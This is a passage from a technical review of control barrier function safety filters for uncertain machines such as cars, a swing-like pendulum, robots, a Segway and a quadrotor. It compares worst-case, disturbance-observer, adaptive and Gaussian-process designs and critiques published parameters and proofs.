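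If $s$ is negative, no choice of $\epsilon$ helps, because even the plain filter has no allowed command. Designers usually make $\epsilon$ small to get a stronger guarantee, but below the limit set by the inequality, the guarantee depends on commands that the machine cannot carry out.

Taking logarithms makes the inequality linear in $\ln\epsilon_0$ and $\lambda$. Li and colleagues sample states from the safe set, tighten each inequality to cover the states between samples, and solve a linear program for the two parameters before the vehicle drives. In a simulated cruise-control test, the leader braked at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s, a constant disturbance of 1.2 m/s² acted on the follower, and the follower's acceleration had to stay between −6 and 0.8 m/s². Their filter stayed within the limits and kept the shortest following distance of the four controllers compared. A version with parameters set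 by hand, in the style of the 2021 paper, briefly exceeded the limits.

However, the published parameters, $\epsilon_0 = 0.0056$ and $\lambda = 0.18$, do not seem to satisfy the paper's inequality at the boundary of the safe set. With both vehicles at a steady 15 m/s and $h = 0$, the slack comes only from the 6 m/s² of available braking, and the inequality requires $\epsilon$ to be at least 0.26, about 46 times the published value. The simulated vehicle may never have come near such a state, but the paper claims that the filter has an allowed command everywhere in the safe set.

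## A swinging pendulum with worst-case, estimated and perfect models

*Generalizing Robust Control Barrier Functions From a Controller Design Perspective* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) simulated a pendulum under filters with three kinds of margin and measured how much each filter's torque differed from an oracle's. The road tests had compared the truck's margins only with one another.

### The swing and its unmodelled motion

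The pendulum is a simple model of a child on a swing. A 30 kg mass hangs 1.75 m below a pivot, and a motor at the pivot can apply a torque $u$. The state consists of the angle $\theta$ and the angular speed $\dot\theta$. The swing has to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, and the safe set is a slightly tilted ellipse that fits inside this limit:

$$h = 1 - 3.65\,\theta^2 - 0.25\,\theta\dot\theta - 0.5\,\dot\theta^2$$

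The nominal controller commands zero torque, so all of the motor's torque comes from the filter. Without a filter, a swing that passes the lowest point at 1.4 rad/s leaves the ellipse even if the child sits still.

The child's movement makes the distance from the pivot to the mass vary as $1.75 + r\sin(\omega t)$, with $r$ up to 0.35 m and $\omega$ up to 6 rad/s, while the filter's model has a constant length. With $r = 0.35$ m and $\omega = 4.8$ rad/s, a filter without a margin lets the swing go past 30 degrees. Children pump a swing at this frequency, which is about twice the swing's natural frequency of 2.4 rad/s.

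The changing length has two effects. Pulling the mass inwards speeds the swing up, and it also makes the motor's torque more effective. Alan and colleagues write both effects as an unknown extra torque $d$ and bound it by

$$|d| \le 310 + 0.4\,|u| \quad \text{(in N·m)}$$

The first number is large; for comparison, gravity pulls the mass back with about 258 N·m at 30 degrees. The second number comes from an approximation that keeps only terms proportional to $r$. By the exact formula, a given torque accelerates the swing 31 percent less than the model predicts at the longest length and 56 percent more at the shortest, so the guarantee strictly holds only for the approximated swing.

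### The worst-case filter and the second-order cone

Jankovic introduced the worst-case design in a 2018 paper, *Robust control barrier functions for constrained stabilization of nonlinear systems*. A function $h$ is a robust CBF if, at every state, some allowed command satisfies the condition with the full worst-case margin. If the disturbance stays within its assumed bound, $h$ never goes below zero, which input-to-state safety does not guarantee. For a disturbance with a constant bound that acts through the motor, the margin is that bound times $\|L_g h\|$, as for the wall robot.

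The term $0.4\,|u|$ makes this harder, because the error now grows with the command that the filter is trying to choose. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, work through the case of an actuator that delivers somewhere between a low and a high multiple of the command. If it delivers between 80 and 120 percent, the error is at most 0.2 times the size of the command. More generally, let the error be at most $d_1\|u\|$. With the error in its worst direction, as in the fixed-size case, the condition becomes

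$$L_f h + L_g h\,u - d_1\,\|L_g h\|\,\|u\| \;\ge\; -\alpha h$$

Because $\|u\|$ is not linear in $u$, the filter's program is no longer quadratic. For a machine with two motors, the permitted commands without the new term are all those on one side of a straight line, and the new term bends that line into a curve. When $L_f h + \alpha h$ is zero and $d_1$ is 0.4, the permitted commands form a wedge containing every direction within 66 degrees of the one that raises $h$ fastest (the cosine of 66 degrees is about 0.4). A command outside the wedge could lower $h$ if the actuators err in the wrong direction.

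Finding the closest command in such a region is a second-order cone program. Each constraint in it requires the length of some vector to be at most a linear expression in the unknowns. The condition above already has that form. The squared distance to the nominal command does not, so the program minimizes a new variable $\rho$ instead and requires $\|u-k\|^2 \le \rho$, which can be rewritten as

$$\left\| \begin{bmatrix} 2(u-k) \\ \rho - 1 \end{bmatrix} \right\| \le \rho + 1$$

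Good solvers exist for these programs, but they generally take longer to solve than a quadratic program. The safety proof also assumes that the filtered command varies with the state without jumps, which Alan and colleagues could not show for more than one motor.

The swing has only one motor, so the cone program reduces to a formula. If a filter with no margin would need a braking torque $n$, the worst-case filter needs

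$$\frac{n + 310}{1 - 0.4}$$

The 310 N·m offsets the disturbance, and the division allows for a motor that achieves only 60 percent of its modelled effect. As $d_1$ approaches 1, the required torque grows without limit.

### Estimating the disturbance

A disturbance observer replaces most of the worst-case bound with a running estimate. Write the true rate of change of $h$ as

$$\dot h = L_f h + L_g h\,u + b$$

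where $b$ is everything the model leaves out. A computer could find $b$ by differentiating the measured $h$ and subtracting the model's prediction, but differentiating a noisy measurement amplifies the noise. Daş and Murray (2022), in *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, used an observer that needs no derivative. It stores one auxiliary number $\xi$ and updates it continually:

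$$\hat b = k\,h - \xi, \qquad \dot\xi = k\,(L_f h + L_g h\,u + \hat b)$$

To see why this works, differentiate the first equation and substitute the second. The known terms cancel and leave

$$\dot{\hat b} = k\,(b - \hat b)$$

The estimate therefore moves towards the true value at a rate proportional to the gap between them, and the constant of proportionality $k$ is the observer gain. With $k = 20$ per second, the estimate closes 63 percent of a gap in 0.05 s.

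If $b$ keeps changing, the estimate trails behind it. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, proved that if $b$ changes no faster than $B$, the error $e = b - \hat b$ satisfies

$$|e(t)| \;\le\; \left(|e_0| - \frac{B}{k}\right)e^{-kt} + \frac{B}{k}$$

where $e_0$ is the error at the start. The bound settles at $B/k$. Call the right-hand side $\bar e(t)$. The filter adds the estimate to its condition and subtracts this bound:

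$$L_f h + L_g h\,u + \hat b - \bar e(t) \;\ge\; -\alpha h$$

Both $\hat b$ and $\bar e$ are fixed numbers when the filter solves its program, so the program is quadratic again, even though part of the disturbance depends on the command.

For the swing, $B$ is about 8 per second squared, so a gain of 20 leaves an error of at most 0.4 per second. When the swing passes the lowest point at 1.4 rad/s, the 310 N·m in the worst-case bound alone subtracts 4.7 per second from the condition, almost twelve times as much. Part of this saving depends on favourable assumptions. Alan and colleagues estimated $B$ from simulations of the worst-case filter, so, like the truck's bound, it comes from runs with a different filter. They also set the initial error to zero.

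The observer has a disadvantage near the top of the swing, where $L_g h$ passes through zero. The worst-case margin vanishes there, but the observer's does not, and no torque can help, so the pendulum's own motion has to satisfy the condition. For the pendulum's $h$, the paper's requirement works out to a gain above $4B$, or 32 per second. The paper states that a gain of 20 meets it, which contradicts its own value of $B$. Of the four gains it compares (20, 25, 30 and 40 per second), only 40 meets the requirement. The simulated swings stayed inside the safe set anyway, perhaps because the estimate was never at its worst exactly where $L_g h$ is zero.

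### The starting error and the limit on the gain

The 2022 observer paper shows how the initial error adds conservatism. Its simulated truck follows a leader over hills of unknown slope, with a decay rate of 0.25 per second. The initial error in $\dot h$ is 10 m/s and the steady error is at most 1 m/s. A constant margin of 10 m/s covers both, but by the formulas it pushes the truck to about 40 m beyond the minimum safe distance. A margin of 1 m/s adds only about 4 m, but a truck that starts at the minimum distance violates the requirement before the estimate has converged. The smaller margin is safe if the truck starts about 11 m inside the safe set and the observer converges faster than the decay rate.

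The same simulation included three earlier designs. Jankovic's worst-case filter was conservative throughout. Daş and Murray's filter subtracts the full error bound from the start, so it was conservative only until that bound decayed. The filter in Wang and Xu's *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* keeps the state in a subset of the safe set. This subset expands as the estimate improves and, with suitable tuning, ends up arbitrarily close to the full safe set. In the truck simulation, the filter overcompensated because the initial error was large.

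A larger $k$ reduces the steady error $B/k$, but delay in the brakes limits how large $k$ can be. The observer predicts the motion as if each command takes effect immediately. If the brakes respond late, the measured motion differs from the prediction, and the observer adds the difference to $\hat b$ as if it were a real disturbance. The filter then corrects for it, and the correction also arrives late. With a high gain, these corrections grow into an oscillation.

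Alan and colleagues found the limit on the gain by linearizing the truck's dynamics with a delay in the command. For a delay of 0.8 s they chose a gain of 0.55 per second, and solving their stability equation at the same decay rate gives a limit of about 0.83 per second. At 0.55 the steady error is 1.96 m/s, which amounts to about 8 m of following distance. A gain of 20 would cut the 8 m to about 0.2 m, but the truck would be unstable. At a delay of 3.2 s, no combination of gain and decay rate is stable. In a simulation with the 0.8 s delay and recorded road and speed data, the truck stayed safe even when the leader braked hard on a steep descent.

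### Shrinking the error term inside the safe set

The third filter for the swing fades the error bound with distance from the boundary, as the truck's tunable margin did:

$$L_f h + L_g h\,u + \hat b - \bar e(t)\,e^{-\lambda h} \;\ge\; -\alpha h$$

The filter still uses the full estimate $\hat b$ everywhere, and only the allowance for its error shrinks as $h$ grows. With $\lambda = 5$, the allowance is down to 8 percent of its full size at $h = 0.5$. At the boundary the exponential is 1, so the guarantee that $h$ stays at or above zero is the same as without fading.

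The table shows the values the formulas give for a swing passing its lowest point while the child sits still, so there is no disturbance and $\hat b$ is zero. Both observers have a gain of 20 per second.

| Filter | Decay rate (per second) | Speed at which braking starts | Braking torque at 1.3 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.5 | 1.22 rad/s | 13 N·m |
| Worst-case | 1.5 | 0.40 rad/s | 539 N·m |
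| Worst-case | 12 | 1.14 rad/s | 347 N·m |
| Observer | 2 | 1.13 rad/s | 36 N·m |
| Observer with fading, $\lambda = 5$ | 2 | 1.23 rad/s | 21 N·m |

At the oracle's decay rate, the worst-case filter starts to brake at a third of the oracle's speed. Raising the decay rate to 12 per second nearly eliminates this early braking, because $\alpha h$ then outweighs the margin well inside the safe set. Near the boundary, $\alpha h$ is small and offsets little of the margin, so the filter brakes very hard. In simulations by Alan and colleagues, decay rates of 12 for the worst-case filter, 2 for the fading observer and 1.5 for the oracle gave almost the same trajectories, but the worst-case filter needed much larger torques.

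### Scoring filters by their distance from the oracle

To compare the designs over many conditions, Alan and colleagues ran the oracle 1,000 times with random starting states, amplitudes and frequencies. At every time step, they computed the torque that each robust filter would have applied in the same state, then averaged the absolute difference from the oracle's torque. They reasoned that a designer with a perfect model could have optimized whatever mattered for the task, so closeness to the oracle is a fair score that does not require choosing a goal.

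The worst-case filter's deviation fell steadily as its decay rate rose, levelling off at about 10 N·m. The observer-based filter had a best decay rate for each gain, and the deviation at that rate fell as the gain rose from 20 to 40 per second. Fading the error bound reduced the best deviation further, and more so at larger $\lambda$.

The worst-case design's plateau at 10 N·m probably reflects the average size of the oracle's torque, not how much caution remains in the design. When the decay rate is very high, $\alpha h$ outweighs every other term at any state strictly inside the safe set, so the filter applies no torque there. The oracle's runs consist of such states, so in the limit the deviation equals the average size of the oracle's own torque. If the curve has really levelled off, a filter that never intervened would also score about 10 N·m. Each observer-based filter, by contrast,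 scores best at a moderate decay rate, where it still intervenes much as the oracle does.

The metric also counts too little torque the same as too much, although only one of them endangers the child. It samples states that the oracle visits, not those that the robust filter would reach, and averaging hides brief peaks like those in the table. The simulation has no delay or sensor noise, so a high gain has no drawback there. Finally, the proofs assume that the motor can deliver any torque. For machines with limited actuators, *Disturbance-robust backup control barrier functions* (Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) extends the backup-controller approach to unmodelled disturbances by bounding how far the disturbed motion can drift from the predicted one.

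### An observer on a slippery slope

In *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, Das and Burdick (2024) tested an observer-based filter on a small tracked robot. The robot drove on a surface inclined at 25 degrees, with patches of carpet that made it slip when only one track was on a patch. The filter's model assumed that the robot moves exactly where it points, at the commanded speed. The filter had to keep the robot at least a set distance from an edge while the nominal controller steered toward a goal that violated this limit. The robot left the safe set with the plain filter but stayed inside it with the observer-based filter.

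The observer estimates the error in each component of the robot's motion, including sideways slip. The motors can cancel slip along the direction of travel, so the controller subtracts that part of the estimate from the command. They cannot push the robot sideways, so the filter accounts for sideways slip only by limiting how close the robot may go. The error bound also includes a measurement noise term that a higher gain does not reduce.

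The published parameters give the filter a margin of about 0.2 m/s. At the decay rate of 1 per second, the robot can stand still 0.2 m inside the boundary. Das and Burdick bounded the unmodelled motion at 1.5 m/s, so a worst-case filter would have needed a margin of 1.5 m/s on a robot whose top speed is 0.5 m/s. Within about 1 m of the boundary, no allowed command would have satisfied that filter's condition. They did not run a worst-case filter, so the experiment confirms that the observer keeps the robot safe but does not measure how much it reduces conservatism. The guarantee also requires the robot to start 1.1 m inside the safe set if the initial error is as large as the bound permits.

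The filter can still require a cone program even with an observer. In some machines the disturbance affects $h$ more directly than the command does, as when a load pushes on a joint that the motor drives through a spring. The condition then involves a second derivative of $h$, and the uncertain estimate can be multiplied by the command. Das and Burdick give a cone program for this case and show that it reduces to a quadratic program for some choices of $h$, including the one in their simulation of a spring-driven joint.

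An observer can also change the safe set. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) describes a barrier function that takes the disturbance estimate as an input. This could help a braking robot on an unknown slope, whose stopping distance depends on the disturbance.

### When only a few numbers are unknown

Often the form of the equations is known and only some constants in them are uncertain, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Cohen, Belta and Tron show how to keep the safety filter a quadratic program in this case, even when the uncertain constants multiply the command (*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*).

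Cohen and colleagues assume that each constant lies in a known interval, so the possible combinations form a box. For any given command, the most harmful combination is at a corner of the box. Writing a separate constraint for every corner would take 1,024 constraints for ten constants. Finding the worst corner is itself a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions all bound the answer to the first. Cohen and colleagues add the dual's variables to the filter's unknowns. If any values of these variables satisfy the condition, the command is safe at every corner. The filter needs one extra variable for each face of the box, or 20 for ten constants. The new constraints are linear because a box has flat sides, whereas the bound $\|d\| \le d_1\|u\|$ led to a cone because it describes a round set.

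The dual reduces the computation but not the worst-case caution. In a simulation with four unknown constants, the system reached its goal safely under the robust filter but stayed well away from the boundary. Cohen and colleagues then added an algorithm that discards values of the constants inconsistent with the recorded motion. After the first update, at 0.3 s, the path was close to that of a filter with the exact model, although the intervals of possible values for the constants were still fairly wide at the end.

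An observer has to keep tracking the disturbance but needs no equation for it. With the parameter method, which does need an equation, every measurement permanently narrows the intervals for the unknown constants, as long as they don't change. If the filter for the swing were given the frequency and phase of the child's movements, the only unknown would be the amplitude $r$, which multiplies a known expression in the approximated model. The filter could then leave out the margin whenever the movement was slowing the swing down. Without the child's timing, it has to apply the 310 N·m bound at every moment.

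## Cars and robots that learn their unknown dynamics

Cohen and colleagues kept every value of an unknown constant that the recorded motion allowed and protected the machine against the worst of them. Adaptive control, an older branch of control engineering, instead updates a single estimate while the machine runs. Taylor and Ames (2019) applied this idea to safety filters in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*. Their example is a car that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The car's drag depends on three constants that engineers usually find by experiment and often get slightly wrong.

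### An estimate that moves to protect the car

The method is easiest to follow on the wall robot. Suppose the floor slopes, so that the robot drifts towards the wall at a constant unknown speed $\theta$ on top of its commanded speed $v$. Then $\dot h = -(v+\theta)$. The filter has an estimate $\hat\theta$, whose error is $\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - \theta$. Taylor and Ames protect a quantity slightly smaller than $h$:

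$$H = h - \frac{\tilde\theta^2}{2\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the estimate changes. Since $\theta$ is constant, the rate of change of $H$ is

$$\dot H = -(v+\hat\theta) + \tilde\theta\left(1 - \frac{\dot{\hat\theta}}{\gamma}\right)$$

If the estimate rises at exactly the rate $\gamma$, the bracket is zero and the unknown error drops out. The filter then enforces the remaining condition, $-(v+\hat\theta) \ge 0$, which it can compute. Then $H$ never falls, and because $h$ is at least as large as $H$, the robot never hits the wall. This works only if $H$ is not negative at the start, so the designer needs a bound $c$ on the initial error and a gain $\gamma$ of at least $c^2/(2h)$, with $h$ evaluated at the starting distance.

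Because the adaptive CBF never allows $H$ to fall, it has nearly the same defect as the early remedy that forbade $h$ from falling. With a gain of 2, an initial estimate of zero and a true drift of 0.2 m/s, the robot moves 1 cm closer to the wall in the first tenth of a second. The estimate then exceeds the true drift, and the filter backs the robot away.

The filter cannot fix this by letting $H$ fall at a rate of up to $\alpha H$, as an ordinary CBF would, because $H$ includes the unknown error and so cannot be computed. Using $\alpha h$ instead lets $H$ fall too fast, since $h$ is larger than $H$. Taylor and Ames use a one-dimensional system whose state must stay between −1 and 1 to prove that this can fail. Under the relaxed condition, the state settles into an oscillation that leaves the interval, whatever the gain.

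For the car, Taylor and Ames instead flattened $h$ so that it is constant everywhere except in a band near the boundary. The filter acts only inside this band, where it keeps the distance to the boundary from shrinking. In simulation, the friction estimates started at ten times their true values, so the model overestimated drag. The car broke the 1.8-second rule under a simple speed controller and under a non-adaptive filter, but kept it under the adaptive filter. Taylor and Ames did not measure how much room the adaptive filter wasted.

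### Tightening the safe set and loosening it again

The flattened barrier has a side effect. At the edge of the band, the filter switches between doing nothing and applying its full correction, so the command chatters. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, removed both the chatter and the ban on approaching the boundary. They replaced the unknown error in $H$ with the largest error possible, $\vartheta$. For the wall robot, the condition becomes

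$$-(v+\hat\theta) \;\ge\; -\alpha\left(h - \frac{\vartheta^2}{2\gamma}\right)$$

The robot may now approach the wall, but only up to a line slightly in front of it. With a gain of 2 and an error of at most 0.5, that line is at $h = 0.5^2/4 = 0.0625$. This margin grows with the square of the error, so an error of at most 0.1 puts the line at $h = 0.0025$. With several unknown constants, the margin is $\tfrac12\vartheta^\top\Gamma^{-1}\vartheta$, where $\vartheta$ lists the largest possible errors and the matrix $\Gamma$ holds the gains.

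A designer could also reduce the conservatism by raising the gain. Lopez and colleagues advise against relying on this, since estimates that change very fast are known to harm a control loop. They instead reduce $\vartheta$ with set-membership identification, which Cohen and colleagues also used. Each measurement of the machine's motion rules out parameter values whose predicted rate of change differs from the measured one by more than $D$. Finding the new limits takes two small linear programs per parameter.

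In one simulation, an aircraft had to fly half a loop without exceeding a pitch rate of 50 degrees per second. Two aerodynamic constants were unknown, one between 0.1 and 0.8 and the other between −3 and 1. The robust adaptive filter without identification was about as cautious as the flattened adaptive filter but did not chatter. With identification, the aircraft reached 97.9 percent of the permitted pitch rate, and the ranges of the two constants shrank by 63.0 and 90.5 percent.

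With a gain of 20, the formula gives a reduction in the allowed pitch rate of $(0.7^2+4^2)/40 = 0.41$ for the initial ranges. If the simulation measures pitch rate in radians per second, that is 24 degrees per second, nearly half the aircraft's limit. With the final ranges, the reduction is about 0.3 degrees per second.

A second manoeuvre, a gentle rocking motion limited to 20 degrees per second, shrank the ranges less, by 16.5 and 77.3 percent, because it revealed little about the first constant. This hardly affected the limit implied by the tightened set, which by the same formula still rose from 15.3 to 19.7 degrees per second, because nearly all of the initial conservatism came from the second constant. Engineers call motion that reveals every constant persistently exciting, and in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (2024),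 the disappearance of conservatism depends on it.

### Which part does the learning

The update rule for the estimate never uses a measured speed. On the wall robot, $\hat\theta$ rises at rate $\gamma$ until it reaches its upper limit, whatever the true drift is. In general, the rule moves the estimate in the direction that makes the current state look more dangerous. Taylor and Ames remark that the estimate need not converge to the true value, or even stay bounded.

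The table shows the consequences for a robot whose drift is 0.2 m/s but is known only to lie between 0 and 0.5 m/s. The decay rate is 1 per second and the gain is 2. The last two rows assume that a measurement has narrowed the range to 0.15 to 0.25 m/s. The values apply once the estimate has reached the top of its range, which takes at most a quarter of a second.

| Filter | Highest permitted command 1 m from the wall | Resting distance |
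|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.80 m/s | 0 m |
| Worst-case | 0.50 m/s | 0.30 m |
| Robust adaptive | 0.44 m/s | 0.36 m |
| Worst-case, after the measurement | 0.75 m/s | 0.05 m |
| Robust adaptive, after the measurement | 0.75 m/s | 0.05 m |

Here the robust adaptive filter is slightly more cautious than the worst-case filter, because it ends up assuming the worst drift and must also stay within the tightened set. All of the improvement comes from identification, after which the two filters perform almost identically. The worst-case filter compares less favourably when a parameter's effect on $h$ changes sign during the motion, because the adaptive estimate then moves back and forth and may not reach its limit. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the adaptive filter's weakness by updating its estimate from prediction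 errors as well as from the gradient of the barrier.

Neither adaptive method above covers an unknown constant that multiplies the command. A car's mass is the standard example, because it determines how much each newton of braking force slows the car. *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023) still described this case as an open field for adaptive CBFs.

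### A Segway that learned without an error band

Often nobody can write down the missing part of the model at all, let alone list its constants. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, fitted neural networks to it. They saved a great deal of learning by ignoring most of the dynamics. The filter only needs the rate of change of $h$, which is a single number, so they learned only the error in that number:

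$$\dot h = \text{model's prediction} + a(x)^\top u + b(x)$$

One network represents $a$, the error in the command's predicted effect, and another represents $b$, the error that does not depend on the command. The computer gets training data by recording $h$ during a run and differentiating it numerically. The filter uses the corrected prediction on the next run, which produces more data. Repeating the cycle matters because a better filter takes the machine to states that earlier runs never reached.

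They first tested this on a simulated Segway whose mass and electrical parameters differed from the model by up to 15 percent. The model-based filter let the Segway tip out of its safe set, but after ten training runs the corrected filter kept it inside. The team gave the learned correction more weight after each run so that a poor early fit could not change the behaviour abruptly.

In a test on a real Segway, the safe set limited how fast the machine could pitch. With the model-based filter, the Segway exceeded this limit on a demanding speed profile. The team recorded three runs of that profile, trained the networks on them and ran the corrected filter, which kept $h$ above zero. They describe this as the first hardware demonstration of the approach. The training runs and the reported comparison used the same profile, so the experiment does not show how the filter behaves on other profiles.

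The corrected filter has no robust margin to cover the networks' remaining errors. If the learned rate is off by up to $\epsilon$, the condition guarantees only that $h$ stays above $-\epsilon/\alpha$. A neural network does not come with a value for $\epsilon$, so the designer cannot tell from the filter alone whether it is safe.

### Adding an error band

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction together with an error band. It compares a new situation with recorded ones and weights the similar ones most heavily, so the band is narrow near the data and wide far from it. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, used one to learn the same scalar error as the Segway team. If $\mu$ is the predicted error in $\dot h$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the filter requires

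$$L_f h + L_g h\,u + \mu(x,u) - \beta\,\sigma(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha h$$

where $L_f h$ and $L_g h$ come from the imperfect model. The factor $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations the filter allows for. Castañeda and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's similarity measure so that $\mu$ is linear in the command and $\sigma$ is the length of a vector that is linear in it. The filter therefore solves a second-order cone program, as the worst-case filter for the swing did.

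Because the error band depends on the command, the filter can be left with no allowed command. Suppose a car has to raise $\dot h$ by 2 m/s to meet the condition, and the best estimate is that each 1 m/s² of commanded braking raises it by 1 m/s. If the error band on that effect is ±0.5, braking at 4 m/s² is guaranteed to raise $\dot h$ by at least 2 m/s. With a band of ±0.8, the filter needs 10 m/s². With ±1 or more, no amount of braking is guaranteed to be enough, since braking might have no effect or even lower $\dot h$.

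Data with little variety in the commands leave a learned model uncertain about other commands. If a driver always braked at about 1 m/s² during recording, the data show how the car behaves at that command, but not how much of the slowing came from the brakes and how much from drag or a slope. To evaluate braking at 5 m/s², the filter has to extrapolate, and the uncertainty band widens with distance from the recorded command.

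Castañeda and colleagues derive an exact test for whether an allowed command exists. With one motor and independent errors, it reduces to a comparison of four numbers. Let $w$ be the estimated effect of the command on $\dot h$ and $\sigma_b$ its standard deviation. Let $z$ be the estimated value of $\dot h + \alpha h$ at zero command and $\sigma_a$ its standard deviation. If $|w| > \beta\sigma_b$, the filter knows which direction of the command helps, and a large enough command always satisfies the condition. If $|w|$ is smaller, an allowed command exists only when $z$ is not negative and

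$$\frac{z^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \frac{w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \;\ge\; \beta^2$$

In that case, the machine must already be nearly safe without help from its motors. With several motors, the first test becomes a check on the sign of one eigenvalue, which a computer can do before solving the optimization problem. The corresponding eigenvector gives the direction of command that best trades safety against uncertainty. The test assumes unlimited motor strength, so a command that passes it may still exceed what the machine can deliver.

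### Seven runs with a car of the wrong mass

The simulated car has a target speed of 24 m/s and follows a vehicle moving at 14 m/s, and it must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. The model gives the car a mass of 1,650 kg, but its real mass is 3,300 kg, and its real rolling resistance is also twice the modelled value. These errors cancel in the car's motion without a command, because doubling both mass and resistance leaves the deceleration unchanged. The model is therefore wrong only about the command's effect, which is half of what it predicts.

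With the model-based filter, the car broke the 1.8-second rule after about 7 seconds. Castañeda and colleagues used the data from this run to train the first Gaussian process. Whenever the filter had no allowed command in a later run, they stopped the simulation, added the new data and started again. The region of states with an allowed command grew from run to run. In the seventh and last run, the filter always found a command, and the car closely matched one with an oracle filter. By then the training set contained 189 points.

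Data from the edge of the feasible region are especially useful. A run that ends there has recorded the states where the uncertainty band was too wide, so the next run gets past them. The commands near the edge are also informative, because strong commands separate the effect of the brakes from everything else. In the braking example above, the required command rises from 4 to 10 m/s² as the band widens from ±0.5 to ±0.8. In these simulations, the filter always became infeasible before the car became unsafe, so after the first run the data came from states near the unsafe region but not inside it.

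The car's model error is simple: a single constant multiplied by the braking force. An engineer who knew that only the mass was wrong could have found the correct mass from one measurement of force and acceleration. The Gaussian process needed 189 points because it assumed far less about the form of the error, and it would need more for a machine with more than two states and one command. The optimization took 7.4 ms per step on a laptop, which is fast enough for a car.

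### A margin that follows the tracking error

Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, apply the safety filter to a reference model instead of the uncertain machine. The reference model is an idealized machine with known dynamics that the computer simulates alongside the real one. The filter adjusts the reference command $r$ to keep the idealized machine safe. An adaptive controller makes the real machine follow the idealized one, and a margin covers the difference between the two.

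Let $e$ be the tracking error, the difference between the real state $x_p$ and the reference state. The margin is

$$(\gamma L_1 + L_2\|A_m\|)\,\|e\| \;+\; L_2\|B_p\|\,\bar\Lambda\left(\bar\Theta_x\|x_p\| + \bar\Theta_r\|r\|\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the decay rate, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ bound how strongly tracking errors affect $h$ and its rate of change. $A_m$ and $B_p$ are known matrices, $\bar\Lambda$ bounds the strength of the actuators, and $\bar\Theta_x$ and $\bar\Theta_r$ bound the errors in the adaptive controller's gains.

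The first part of the margin vanishes as the real machine learns to follow the reference, but the second part remains because the bounds are constants that the designer fixes beforehand. For example, if both gain-error bounds are 0.1, the state and the reference command each have size 2, and everything else is 1, then a tracking error of 0.3 gives a margin of 1.0, and perfect tracking still leaves 0.4. A quadrotor's state includes its position, so its margin also grows with its distance from the coordinate origin the designer chose.

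Autenrieb and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to fly around a sphere with wrong drift and actuator models. It collided under the plain filter and under a filter on the reference model with no margin. The adaptive and robust adaptive CBFs kept it safe, but its path oscillated because the adaptive controller and the adaptive filter interfered with each other. With the new filter, the path was smoother and stayed a consistent distance from the sphere. They show the paths only as plots and do not quantify conservatism.

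Some of the mathematics does not match the test. Two terms in the printed optimization problem have the wrong sign, so a larger reference command appears to loosen the constraint when the derivation requires it to tighten. The quadrotor's commands are accelerations, but its $h$ depends only on position, so the command does not appear in the first derivative of $h$. The simulation presumably used an extension that the paper does not describe. The proof also assumes that $h$ changes at the same rate for the real and reference machines whenever the tracking error is constant. This is false near a sphere, because two quadrotors flying side by side approach its surface at different rates.

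### What the designer has to know beforehand

In a survey of the field, Alan and colleagues observe that adaptive filters rely on limits on the parameters, learned filters typically rely on limits on how fast the unknown dynamics can vary, and probabilistic filters rely on confidence bounds. Learning replaces a bound on the whole disturbance with one of these, which is usually easier to justify. But if the new bound is wrong, the filter becomes less cautious where caution is needed.

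This can happen with set-membership identification. Suppose the designer of the wall robot assumes that measured drift is accurate to 0.05 m/s, but the true error is 0.1 m/s. A reading of 0.1 m/s then gives a range of 0.05 to 0.15 m/s, which excludes the true drift of 0.2 m/s. The filter settles at $h = -0.05$ m, which means the robot hits the wall. The same thing happens if the drift changes after the measurement because the robot has moved to a steeper floor. Lopez and colleagues treat $D$ as a tuning parameter for conservatism, but a designer who lowers it to remove the last few percent of conservatism also gives up the safety guarantee.

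The Gaussian process has a similar weak point in $\beta$. The theorem behind the method gives

$$\beta = \sqrt{2\eta^2 + 300\,\kappa\,\ln^3\!\left(\frac{N+1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\eta$ bounds how irregular the unknown function can be, $\kappa$ measures how much the data could reveal, $N$ is the number of data points and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Nobody can read $\eta$ off the data. Even without it, and with $\kappa$ as low as 1, 189 points and a failure probability of 5 percent give a $\beta$ of about 410. A band of 410 standard deviations would leave few allowed commands unless the measurements were almost free of noise. A designer will be tempted to choose a much smaller $\beta$ by hand, and the theorem then no longer supports the 95 percent.

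Collecting the data is also risky. The Gaussian process was trained on a first run that ended in a violation, and the Segway's three training runs used a profile that violated its limit. Such violations are harmless in simulation. On the Segway, the team had chosen the pitch-rate limit that was violated. A designer can make violations of a chosen limit harmless by setting the safe set well short of real danger during training, which adds conservatism, but only temporarily. The simulated car's later runs stopped when the filter had no allowed command. A car on a road cannot stop the experiment this way, so it needs a backup controller that can take over and remain safe with the same uncertain brakes.

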